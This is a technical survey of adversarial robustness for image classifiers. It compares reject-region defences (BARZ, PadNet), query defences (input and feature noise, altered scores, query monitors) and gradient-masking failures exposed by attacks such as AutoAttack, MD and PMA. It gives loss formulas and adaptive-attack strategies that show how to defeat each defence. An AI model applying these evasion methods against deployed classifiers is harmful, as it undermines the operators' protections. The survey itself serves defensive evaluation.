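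This calculation treats a needless refusal as being as bad as a wrong label. A refusal may be much less serious if the operator can pass refused inputs to a person, and the defence is then worthwhile at a lower rate of attack. BARZ-8 also needs eight trained networks and runs all eight for each answer.

### How much depends on secrecy

Mahmood and colleagues tested BARZ only against black-box attackers. They assume the attacker knows how the operator generates the random patterns but not which ones the operator drew. They point out that an attacker can't train a substitute for every possible pattern, because there are exponentially many.

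An attacker who knows the method may not need the exact patterns. They could train several substitutes with their own patterns and image sizes, then search for a perturbation that fools all of them. Djilani and colleagues found that attacks on robust models worked much better when the substitute was also robust, and a substitute built like BARZ might bring a similar gain. Mahmood and colleagues' tests used a single small network without transformations as the substitute.

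White-box access would probably defeat most of the protection. The eight networks had no adversarial training, and an attacker with access to their gradients could raise the score of one wrong class in all eight at once. HopSkipJump got all eight to agree on 61% of images using only labels, so a white-box attacker can do at least that well. Researchers can test this because a public repository, *Code corresponding to the Barrier Zone (BARZ) defense paper*, includes trained CIFAR-10 models. An operator would have to train new networks with new secret patterns, because anyone can download the released ones.

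### Training a class for "none of the above"

PadNet, developed by Barton at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, puts the reject region inside a single network. It adds a "none of the above" (NOTA) class to the usual ones, so a CIFAR-10 network has 11 outputs instead of 10. Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, a master's thesis supervised by Barton, describes an early version with two sources of NOTA training images:

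- Boundary padding adds Gaussian noise to ordinary images, which fills the sparse space between classes.
- Adversarial mixup blends an image with its own adversarial version, which fills the space close to each class.

Most attacks stop just past the old boundary, so they should end up in the NOTA region. As with BARZ, an attack succeeds only if the network outputs neither the correct class nor NOTA.

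Early PadNet models used a single attack to generate their NOTA images. Kallis warns that this can leave the NOTA class in pockets, with stretches between them where two real classes still touch. His own method, 3-Mix, therefore blends an image x with three adversarial versions of it, made with a Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and Square:

x_mix = αx + ((1 − α)/3) · (x′₁ + x′₂ + x′₃)

Here α is a random weight. For example, if a colour value is 120 in the original and 128, 112 and 124 in the three altered versions, a weight of 0.4 gives 120.8. The network must learn to label the original correctly but refuse an image whose value at that point differs by less than one step. Kallis reports that the models keep high accuracy on unaltered images. They may do so by learning to recognise traces that attacks leave in an image, in which case a new kind of attack might not trigger a refusal.

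Kallis tested the models on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, including PGD, AutoAttack and Square. The average success rate was 12% against the best 3-Mix model, compared with 77% against a network trained with ordinary mixup. The 12% average could hide a complete failure against one attack, because it would be about the same if nine attacks succeeded on 2% of images and the tenth on all of them. Three of the ten attacks had also supplied the training images, and each test used only 100 adversarial examples.

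An ordinary attack is also poorly suited to a network with a NOTA class. An untargeted attack such as PGD only tries to make the network doubt the correct class, and NOTA is often the easiest alternative to reach. Suppose the scores for "cat", "dog" and NOTA are 5, 3 and 1 for an unaltered cat picture, and PGD changes them to 2, 3 and 6. The loss has risen sharply, but the network refuses the image and the attack has failed. An attacker who knows about the NOTA class would instead maximise

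max z_k(x̂) − max{ z_y(x̂), z_NOTA(x̂) }, where k runs over the wrong real classes

In the example this value is 3 − 6 = −3, so the attacker would keep going, now lowering the NOTA score as well as the cat score. Once the value is positive, the network gives a wrong label.

Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, adapted existing attacks to networks with a NOTA class. They conclude that adding such a class does not by itself solve the problem of evasion attacks, and released their attacks so that others can test similar defences. Jatho and Barton helped propose the barrier class in 2021, so this negative result comes from researchers with a stake in the idea.

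Training a NOTA class does not guarantee that it surrounds the real classes. The Lipschitz detector of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues has a proof of this for a stated budget, on networks with a known Lipschitz constant. With PadNet or BARZ, an operator can only estimate the distance to a wrong label by attacking the classifier.

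## How do defences aimed only at query attacks compare with a wider margin?

Randomness gave BARZ-8R6 most of its protection against query attacks, and an operator can use randomness without a reject region. Query-specific defences disturb or detect the attacker's search but leave the decision boundary roughly where it was. Most of them can be added to a trained network with little or no further training. But an image with a margin of 2/255 still has a margin of about 2/255 afterwards, so an attacker who finds its adversarial examples another way can still use them.

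### Adding noise to each query

A score-based attack compares the model's scores for different inputs. Square, for example, tests whether a patch lowers the logit margin. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) make this comparison unreliable by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every input before the network classifies it.

Suppose a patch lowers the true logit margin by 0.05, and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each answer. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the attacker wrongly discards the patch 36% of the time. Sending each input ten times and averaging the answers lowers that error rate to 13% but takes ten times as many queries.

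Qin and colleagues show that the defence's effect depends on the ratio of the size of the operator's noise, ν, to the size of the attacker's changes, μ. For attacks that estimate a gradient from scores, their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². When ν equals μ, the bound is about six times what it would be without noise. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the attack takes longer, but their experimental results broadly follow the ratio.

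An attacker can improve the ratio by making larger changes. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 gave almost no protection against NES, a gradient-estimating attack, when NES's changes were also of size 0.01. But the attacker can't keep increasing the changes, because larger ones make the gradient estimate worse. On ImageNet, NES's failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8% when the changes grew from 0.01 to 0.05.

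Researchers disagree about how much noise is enough to stop query attacks. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported that even small noise neutralises most of them with almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Qin and colleagues argue that such tests overestimate how well small noise works because they don't let the attacker make larger changes.

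In the following results, Qin and colleagues tuned both the size of the changes and the number of repeated queries for each attack. The attacker had 10,000 queries and an l-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The table gives clean accuracy and the share of Square attacks that failed, in percent:

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: Square failed | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: Square failed |
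|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60 | 2.0 | 74.90 | 0 |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.60 | 11.6 | 73.00 | 10.1 |
| Noise of 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 92.40 | 37.8 | 71.15 | 14.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.48 | 49.9 | 61.60 | 15.9 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training does much better than noise but loses 3 to 4 more points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, fine-tuning plus noise nearly matches adversarial training against Square and keeps almost 10 points more clean accuracy. It also does much better than adversarial training against three of the other six attacks, including Bandit, a gradient-estimating attack (60.3% of attacks failed, compared with 41.6%).

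Noise of this size does little to widen margins. Even with randomised smoothing's majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies, noise of 0.02 could certify an l2 radius of at most about 0.064, while an l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 norm as large as 1.74. Qin and colleagues deliberately avoid voting because it multiplies the computation and gives the attacker more consistent answers.

### Adding noise inside the network

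Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the hidden features that the network computes between its input and its output. Their analysis treats the network as linear near the image and compares two effects on the score. Let r be the variance that the operator's noise adds to the difference between two answers, divided by the variance that the attacker's change causes. The chance that the attacker makes the wrong choice is then

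1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(1/√r)

When r is 1, the attacker chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. As r grows, the error rate approaches one half, the rate for random guessing, so extra noise eventually stops helping.

The choice of layer matters because r also depends on how steeply the score changes with the features relative to how steeply it changes with the input. Nguyen and colleagues found that this ratio rises as an image moves towards an adversarial example, so the noise interferes more as the attack proceeds. At deeper layers, they could also add noise that hindered the attacker more for the same loss of clean accuracy.

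Their theory assumes that the noise leaves the network's average answer unchanged, so every adversarial example for the original network is also one for the noisy network. The margins therefore stay the same, and all the protection comes from disrupting the attacker's search.

On ImageNet, a vision transformer called DeiT had 69.1% accuracy with feature noise against the Square attack with 10,000 queries, compared with 67.2% with input noise and 0% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 80.8%. Both defences protected the older VGG19 network much less. Its accuracy under attack was 22.2% with feature noise and 17.8% with input noise, and it lost about 3 points of clean accuracy.

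Averaging removes much of this protection. Nguyen and colleagues let Square send each input 5 or 10 times to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, whose clean accuracy was about 95% with either kind of noise (accuracy under attack in percent):

| Times each input is sent | Total queries | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 52.9 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 42.0 | 45.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
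| 5 | 5,000 | 34.8 | 40.4 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 21.1 |

Averaging repeated queries helps the attacker even when the total stays at 1,000 queries, which leaves only a tenth as many steps. With 10,000 queries, most of the protection is gone. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern for Square on CIFAR-10, where ten repeats and no extra queries cut the attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%. NES on ImageNet gained nothing from repeats at a fixed budget, because the number of steps mattered more than accuracy. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, because their upper bound on the attack's error stays above zero however often the attacker repeats a query. The true error could be much lower than that bound.

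### Altering the scores

The operator can also leave the input alone and change the scores before returning them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, alter the logit margin so that progress towards the boundary looks like failure. Their linear version, AAA-linear, divides the possible margins into intervals of width 6 and reflects each margin about the midpoint a of its interval:

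reported margin = a − (real margin − a)

For margins between 0 and 6 the midpoint is 3, so the operator reports a real margin of 4 as 2. Square discards a patch that lowers the real margin to 3, because the reported margin rises to 3, and keeps a patch that raises the real margin to 5, because the reported margin falls to 1. The attacker therefore tends to move the image away from the boundary, and succeeds only if a single change carries it across.

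The reported margin never changes sign, so the label stays the same. The operator produces the altered scores by running 100 steps of a small optimisation on the logits, which also moves the top probability towards a more accurate confidence value. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.52% to 2.46%. The optimisation raised the time per image on a WideResNet-28 from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds, and the extra time doesn't grow with the size of the network.

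The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square at 8/255, in percent:

| Defence | Clean | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78 | 39.38 | 0.09 |
| Input noise | 91.05 | 60.83 | 49.15 |
| Adversarial training | 87.02 | 78.30 | 67.44 |
| Altered scores | 94.84 | 81.36 | 80.59 |

In these tests, altering the scores protects a classifier better than adversarial training does, without lowering clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, a WideResNet-50 with altered scores kept 62.5% accuracy after 2,500 queries, compared with 51.1% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 77.2% with altered scores and 66.3% with adversarial training. Input noise does far better here than in Qin and colleagues' table because the attack has a smaller budget, makes fewer queries and does no averaging.

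Altering a classifier's scores doesn't stop an attacker who uses only its labels. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences against SignFlip, a decision-based attack, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Accuracy under this attack was 20.5% with no defence and 20.4% with altered scores. Adding noise to the input kept accuracy at 85.5%, and adding it to the features kept accuracy at 82.5%, but these defences lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Chen, Huang and colleagues say their method doesn't help against decision-based, transfer or white-box attacks because it hardly changes the decision boundary.

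They consider the gap acceptable because decision-based attacks need thousands of queries. In their test, an undefended CIFAR-10 network still had 94.1% accuracy after 2,500 queries from one such attack, RamBo, at an l2 budget of 1.5. Their reasoning looks optimistic, because HopSkipJump reached a median l2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries on another undefended CIFAR-10 network. The number of queries an adversary needs therefore depends on which decision-based attack they use.

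Attackers who keep using the scores can also adapt. When Square kept the patches that raised the reported margin instead of those that lowered it, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen, Huang and colleagues then replaced the reflection with a smooth sine curve, which held accuracy at 76.4% against the same attack. An attacker who knew the width of the intervals could also undo the reflection and approximately recover the real margin, because reflecting a number twice about the same midpoint gives back the original. Neither of their two adaptive attacks does this.

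### Randomising only low-confidence inputs

Noise lowers clean accuracy because it affects honest users' images as well as attackers' queries. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) reduces this loss by switching the defence on only when the network's top probability is below a threshold τ. Decision-based attackers must explore the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the top probability. That probability is at most one half, so any threshold above one half covers the whole boundary. Most ordinary images have a much higher top probability. It was above 90% for about 90% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images.

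They tested the idea with PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump built for classifiers that give random answers. The attacker had 20,000 queries and an l2 budget of 3. The table shows a CIFAR-10 network with input noise of 0.05 (in percent):

| Threshold τ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise never on) | 95 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 94 | 59 |
| 0.97 | 87 | 64 |
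| 0.99 | 83 | 71 |
| 1 (noise always on) | 82 | 71 |

A threshold of 0.8 recovers 12 of the 13 points of clean accuracy lost to constant noise, and keeps half of the gain in accuracy under attack. Each accuracy under attack was measured on only 100 images, so differences of less than about 10 points could be chance.

The attack was also weak. An undefended network kept 47% accuracy at an l2 distance of 3, although HopSkipJump, with as many queries, usually found adversarial examples at a small fraction of that distance on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet, PopSkipJump succeeded on only 3% of the images that the undefended network classified correctly. Adding noise of 0.05 to every input raised the success rate to 9%. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to noise flipping labels more easily when there are many classes. Because PopSkipJump rarely succeeded even without the noise, these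 tests can't show that noise protects ImageNet networks against it.

With deterministic JPEG compression in place of noise, and at about 91% clean accuracy, the method kept 84% accuracy under SurFree, a decision-based attack that uses the geometry of the boundary. An adversarially trained network kept 76%. Under PopSkipJump, adversarial training did better, with 83% accuracy compared with 43% for the method using random cropping. The 84% is the best result from many settings, and accuracy varied widely between them. For one JPEG quality, accuracy under SurFree was 44% at a threshold of 0.9, 83% at 0.97 and 65% at 0.99.

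Zimmer and colleagues designed their method mainly for decision-based attacks. A score-based attacker can read the network's confidence and make undisturbed progress until that confidence drops below the threshold. A transferred example that the network misclassifies with high confidence never triggers the defence.

### Watching for similar queries

Stateful detection monitors the sequence of queries without changing the input or the answer. An attack with Square or HopSkipJump sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. The operator compares each new query with stored earlier ones and treats a run of near-copies as a sign of an attack. The network and its clean accuracy stay the same, but a customer with good reason to submit many similar images, such as video frames, could trigger a false alarm.

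The operator has to store past queries and search through them. At the rate Google's vision service accepted in 2019, one customer could add 2.6 million records a day. Qin and colleagues point out that the storage and searching required become very large if the operator has to keep a long history.

Adaptive attackers have defeated published query monitors, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) cites a study of such defences whose title includes the phrase "Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks". Monitors also have nothing to detect when the attacker develops the image on a surrogate model or a stolen copy and submits only the finished version.

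### Adding a query defence to a robust network

Query defences and margin training work on different things, so an operator can use both. The table compares them under Square, in percent. Qin and colleagues' figures are the share of attacks that failed, and the others are accuracy under attack:

| Experiment | Queries | Adversarial training alone | Query defence alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
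| Input noise, CIFAR-10 (Qin and colleagues) | 10,000 | 49.9 | 11.6 | 73.0 |
| Input noise, ImageNet (Qin and colleagues) | 10,000 | 15.9 | 10.1 | 38.6 |
| Feature noise, CIFAR-10 (Nguyen and colleagues) | 1,000 | 32.5 | 37.6 | 77.8 |
| Altered scores, CIFAR-10 (Chen, Huang and colleagues) | 2,500 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
| Altered scores, ImageNet (Chen, Huang and colleagues) | 2,500 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 59.7 |

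Noise and adversarial training together do much better than either alone. One reason is that an adversarially trained network tolerates more noise, so Qin and colleagues could raise the noise from 0.02 to 0.05 and lose only 2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet. Another probable reason is that the network's scores change less with each small step the attacker takes, so the same amount of noise hides more of the change.

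At these perturbation budgets, adding adversarial training to altered scores does not improve accuracy against the Square attack, and on ImageNet it lowers accuracy because the robust network starts with lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training helps more when the perturbation budget is large. At an l2 budget of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy after 2,500 queries was 25.2% with adversarial training alone, 63.5% with altered scores alone and 73.7% with both.

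Altering the scores raised the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the Square attack from 67.4% to 80.1% without moving its decision boundary, so the gains in the "Both" column do not reflect wider margins. About 13 of every 100 images still had adversarial examples that Square had found easily before the scores were altered. The network's margins continue to protect the other images against attackers that use gradients, a surrogate model or only labels.

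Work in 2026 has concentrated on defending against score-based attacks, as in *Random Logit Scaling*, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* and *Dashed Line Defense*, which is aimed at attackers who adapt to the defence. Random scaling can hide an attacker's progress. Suppose a patch lowers the logit margin from 4 to 3.8, but the operator multiplies the scores by 0.9 before the patch and by 1.1 after it. The attacker sees the margin rise from 3.6 to 4.18 and discards a good patch. Scaling doesn't change the label, so it does nothing against a decision-based attacker.

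### The three approaches compared

A defence against one kind of query helps little if the attacker can easily switch to another. An attacker who can see a model's scores can also see its labels, or can train a surrogate on a similar data set to craft transfer attacks. Qin and colleagues leave transfer attacks to future work, as do Nguyen and colleagues. In Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the randomised Xie defence did slightly worse than no defence under pure transfer. An attacker who has the parameters can run the network without the noise, the altered scores or the monitor.

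A query-specific defence therefore suits an operator who can't retrain the network, keeps its parameters secret and mainly wants to slow attacks. An operator who needs protection after the parameters leak has to widen the margin. The table summarises the evidence, using CIFAR-10 results where they exist. The experiments used different networks and attack budgets, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful.

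| Approach | White-box | Transfer | Score-based queries | Decision-based queries | Clean accuracy lost | Training cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin training (adversarial training) | Partial: 47–75% accuracy under AutoAttack | Good | Good: 67% after 2,500 queries | Good | About 8–10 points, less for the best models | About 10 times ordinary training | None |
| Reject region (BARZ) | Not tested, probably weak | Good, counting refusals | Not tested | Moderate, good if randomised | 15–17 points | Eight ordinary networks | Six to eight networks per answer |
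| Noise on every query | None | Little or none | Moderate, weak once the attacker averages | Good against attacks that expect fixed answers, moderate otherwise | 1–4 points | None, or brief fine-tuning | Almost none |
| Altered scores | None | None | Good: 81% after 2,500 queries | None | None | None | About 0.15 ms per image |
| Defence on low-confidence inputs only | None | Little or none | Not tested | Varies widely with the attack | 0–4 points at the better settings | None | A second pass for low-confidence inputs |
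| Query monitor | None | None | Until the attacker adapts | Until the attacker adapts | None, apart from false alarms | None | Storing and searching past queries |

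## Why have some margin-based results collapsed under a stronger attack?

Training for wider margins can accidentally make a network harder to attack with gradients while leaving its decision boundary close to the images. For example, one of Brooks and colleagues' large-margin networks seemed robust under APGD-CE, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but its accuracy fell almost to zero under AutoAttack.

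### How rounding removes the gradient

Most gradient attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ p_k · ∇z_k, where k runs over the other classes

Following the first part lowers the correct class's score, and following the second raises the other classes' scores. If the network is very confident in the correct class, the factors 1 − p_y and p_k are tiny.

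Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is 2 higher. Then p_y is 0.88 and both factors are 0.12. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the lead to 20 and reduces both factors to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Computers usually store such numbers in single precision, which can't distinguish values just below 1 that differ by less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so they round p_y to exactly 1 and 1 − p_y becomes zero.

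At a lead of 20, the attacker still has the second part of the gradient, because single precision can store much smaller numbers near zero. That part also disappears once the lead passes about 104. In half precision, a coarser format, a lead of 20 is enough to remove both. When the gradient is zero, PGD doesn't move the image, even though the boundary is as close as before.

When almost all of the gradient is zero, an attacker can fix this by dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss, which doesn't change any label. Croce and Hein (2020) did this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with a method for controlling where its decision boundary lies. PGD was ineffective with the original scores, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero, but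 dividing the scores made it much stronger. APGD-CE also failed on this network, leaving 79.67% accuracy when AutoAttack left 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had not relied on an attack that failed this way, and they reported 43.17%.

Another solution is to attack the logit margin directly by maximising max z_k − z_y. This loss has no exponentials, so a large lead doesn't shrink its gradient. But it still depends on the scale of the scores, and an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

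DLR = −(z_y − max z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, DLR is −2/3. Multiplying the scores by 10 gives a DLR of −20/30, which is the same.

Across 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks, the same improved version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. The gap can be far larger on a single network. One had 89.48% accuracy when the attacker used cross-entropy and 0% when the attacker used DLR and targeted each wrong class in turn.

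### When one score hides the other

An attack on the logit margin can still go the wrong way. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, split its gradient into two parts:

∇(z_max − z_y) = ∇z_max − ∇z_y

z_max is the highest score among the wrong classes. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the attacker follows the larger one, which may lead away from the nearest error.

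Suppose an attacker can move an input by up to 2 units left or right. The correct class scores 5 and its rival scores 2. Each unit to the right lowers the correct score by 1 and the rival's by 0.2, so an attacker that uses the gradient to shrink the gap goes right. At the limit the scores are 3 and 1.6, and the label is still correct. Going left would have changed the label, because both scores rise at first but the correct score levels off at 5.5 while the rival's climbs to 6.

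The margin decomposition (MD) attack follows the two parts separately before combining them. The attacker takes 100 steps from a random starting point:

1. For the first 20 steps, the attacker only raises the rival's score. In the next run, from a new starting point, the attacker only lowers the correct class's score, and the runs continue to alternate.
2. For the other 80 steps, the attacker maximises the whole logit margin.

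Each stage starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and then shrinks them towards zero. In the example, the run that only raises the rival's score moves left and finds the error.

One cause of imbalance is label smoothing, a training method that replaces a label such as "cat" with a mixture that gives the other classes a small equal share. The network learns to score all the wrong classes alike, so their scores change little with the input and the correct class's part of the gradient dominates. Ma and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without it and attacked them at 8/255 (accuracy in percent):

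| Training | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary + label smoothing | 10.86 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial training + label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Under PGD, label smoothing seems to add almost 6 points to adversarial training. Under MD it adds nothing.

In a retest of 17 published defences, MD brought accuracy for six of them more than 2 points below the lowest accuracy under any other single attack tested. The largest correction was for adversarial interpolation training, which uses smoothed labels. Its accuracy was 73.05% under PGD, 45.07% under MD and 36.46% under AutoAttack.

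The usual warning signs of gradient masking did not appear. On four of the affected defences, PGD succeeded more often than FGSM, transfer attacks and a query attack, and it always succeeded when Ma and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation. They also tried 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples. More computation helped only slightly, with 100 random starts of 400 steps each lowering the accuracy of the adversarial interpolation defence from 72.48% to 70.70%.

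### GAIRAT: weighting images by distance

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives images near the decision boundary more weight in the loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) motivates this weighting with the finding that more training images become hard to attack as adversarial training proceeds. Their losses can outweigh those of the few images an attacker can still flip.

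The trainer estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to change its predicted label. Images that need fewer steps get larger weights, and the trainer rescales the weights to average 1. In a batch of four, for example, raw weights of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 become 1.67, 1.67, 0.33 and 0.33. All images have equal weight for the first 30 epochs, while the boundary is still poorly formed.

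Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked a GAIRAT network with a slightly modified PGD that multiplies the network's scores by 10 before computing the cross-entropy loss. The next table compares the published accuracies with the accuracies they measured, in percent, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. PGD+ uses 40 steps and five random starts. Friendly adversarial training uses milder adversarial examples than standard adversarial training.

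| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, scores × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.62 | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 88.18 | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Under ordinary PGD-20, GAIRAT was 7.0 points ahead of adversarial training. It was 2.8 points behind when each network was tested against the stronger version of PGD-20 for that network, either with or without multiplying the scores. Multiplying the scores weakened the attack on the other two networks, so an attacker has to search for the right multiplier for each network.

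Multiplying the scores does the opposite of the division that cures rounding. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to GAIRAT's weights, which they argue cause a subtle form of gradient masking. The formula for the cross-entropy gradient suggests one way this could happen. Suppose that among ten classes the correct one scores 1, its main rival 0.8 and the other eight 0. The main rival has a probability of 17% and the other eight have 62% between them, so the attacker mostly tries to raise scores that are far behind. After multiplication by 10, the main rival accounts for 99.7% of the probability that isn't on the correct class, and the attacker concentrates on it. This explanation holds only if GAIRAT networks produce low, evenly spread scores, and Hitaj and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

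They also did not run AutoAttack on this network. GAIRAT's developers had reported 59% under AutoAttack, but for a network trained with extra, automatically labelled images. Carmon and colleagues' network, which used such images without GAIRAT's weights, reached 59.53% in Croce and Hein's tests, so the extra data probably accounts for most of GAIRAT's 59%.

Other weighting methods have the same weakness. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that accuracy tends to fall for both GAIRAT and MAIL, a similar method, as the multiplier rises from 0.1 to 100. For SOVR, the loss proposed in that paper, AutoAttack was stronger than the scaling attack. The paper notes that earlier methods tended to be designed to resist PGD, whereas SOVR was designed to resist AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a better target, but a defence tuned to it could also look more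 robust than it is until someone builds a stronger attack.

### MMA under AutoAttack

MMA, which trains each image at its own nearest boundary point, lost less than GAIRAT when retested. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10 networks at l-infinity budgets of about 8/255 (in percent):

| Training | Published | AutoAttack | Drop | APGD-CE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 | 44.75 |
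| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 | 55.28 |
| MMA | 47.18 | 41.44 | 5.74 | 50.12 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 | 71.40 |

MMA's accuracy drops nearly twice as much as that of ordinary adversarial training. The two are almost level in the published figures, but MMA is 2.6 points behind under AutoAttack. The MMA network was smaller, which may explain part of its lower accuracy but doesn't obviously explain the larger drop.

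The last column shows that most of the MMA network's extra drop comes from targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. With APGD-CE alone, the adversarially trained network's accuracy is within 0.7 points of its accuracy under AutoAttack, but the MMA network's is 8.7 points higher. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR still leaves the MMA network at 50.26% accuracy. Targeting each wrong class lowers that to 41.74%, but lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 46.03% to 44.28%.

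This fits Ma and colleagues' explanation of MMA's imbalanced gradients. MMA pushes back the boundary with the nearest class until another class becomes the nearest, so all the wrong classes end up at similar distances with similar scores, much as with label smoothing. An attack that targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score may then pick a poor target. Ma and colleagues inferred this from how MMA works and did not test it by changing the method.

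MMA and GAIRAT also use PGD to estimate distances. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the search isn't guaranteed to find the shortest successful perturbation. If PGD misses a nearby boundary point, MMA trains the image at a point that is too far out and GAIRAT gives the image too little weight, so an image that needs protection gets too little of it.

### Measuring the gap in probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which maximises the gap between two probabilities instead of two scores:

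L = p_max − p_y

p_max is the highest probability among the wrong classes. For scores of 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the logit-margin loss is −2 and the probability-margin loss is −0.73. If the third score rises from 0 to 1, the logit-margin loss stays at −2 but the probability-margin loss improves to −0.68. The attacker therefore gets credit for progress towards any wrong class.

The gradient of this loss combines two others:

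∇L = p_y · ∇CE + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The first term is the cross-entropy attack, which raises all the wrong classes according to their probabilities. The second concentrates on the leading wrong class. At the start, p_y is usually much larger than p_max, so the attacker explores several classes. Near the boundary, the two are almost equal, and the attacker focuses more on the leading class.

Xie and colleagues compared the losses on 29 of the most robust networks on RobustBench. The table gives accuracy in percent under 100 steps of PGD with each loss, under AutoAttack, and under the full PMA, which adds the two-stage search from the MD attack.

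| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin | Full PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RWRN-70-16 | 73.98 | 72.03 | 71.94 | 71.76 | 71.10 | 71.10 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed classifier | 74.96 | 69.55 | 69.52 | 69.49 | 68.43 | 68.06 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.19 | 43.93 | 43.90 | 43.66 | 42.83 | 42.68 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.47 | 59.80 | 59.31 | 57.97 | 57.35 | 57.26 |

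Attacking with the probability margin left every network with lower accuracy than any of the other three losses did, by 0.03 to 1.56 points against the strongest of them. The difference was largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points, probably because its 1,000 classes give the attacker more wrong classes to choose from. The full PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 networks in about 3% of the time. Combining it with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn gave slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every network, in about a quarter of the time.

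Even AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples. When Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks, the mixed classifier's accuracy fell to 67.07%, about one point below AutoAttack's figure. On the other nine CIFAR-10 networks, the difference was at most 0.18 points. Errors that once reached 30 points are now about one point for the best published models.

The probability margin does not remove the rounding problem. With two classes, its gradient equals the logit margin's gradient multiplied by 2 · p_y · (1 − p_y). When the correct class's logit leads by 20, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so a very confident network can still mask its gradients from PMA. The networks in Xie and colleagues' tests came from the top of a leaderboard that already uses AutoAttack, so their results don't show how well PMA works on networks with severe masking.

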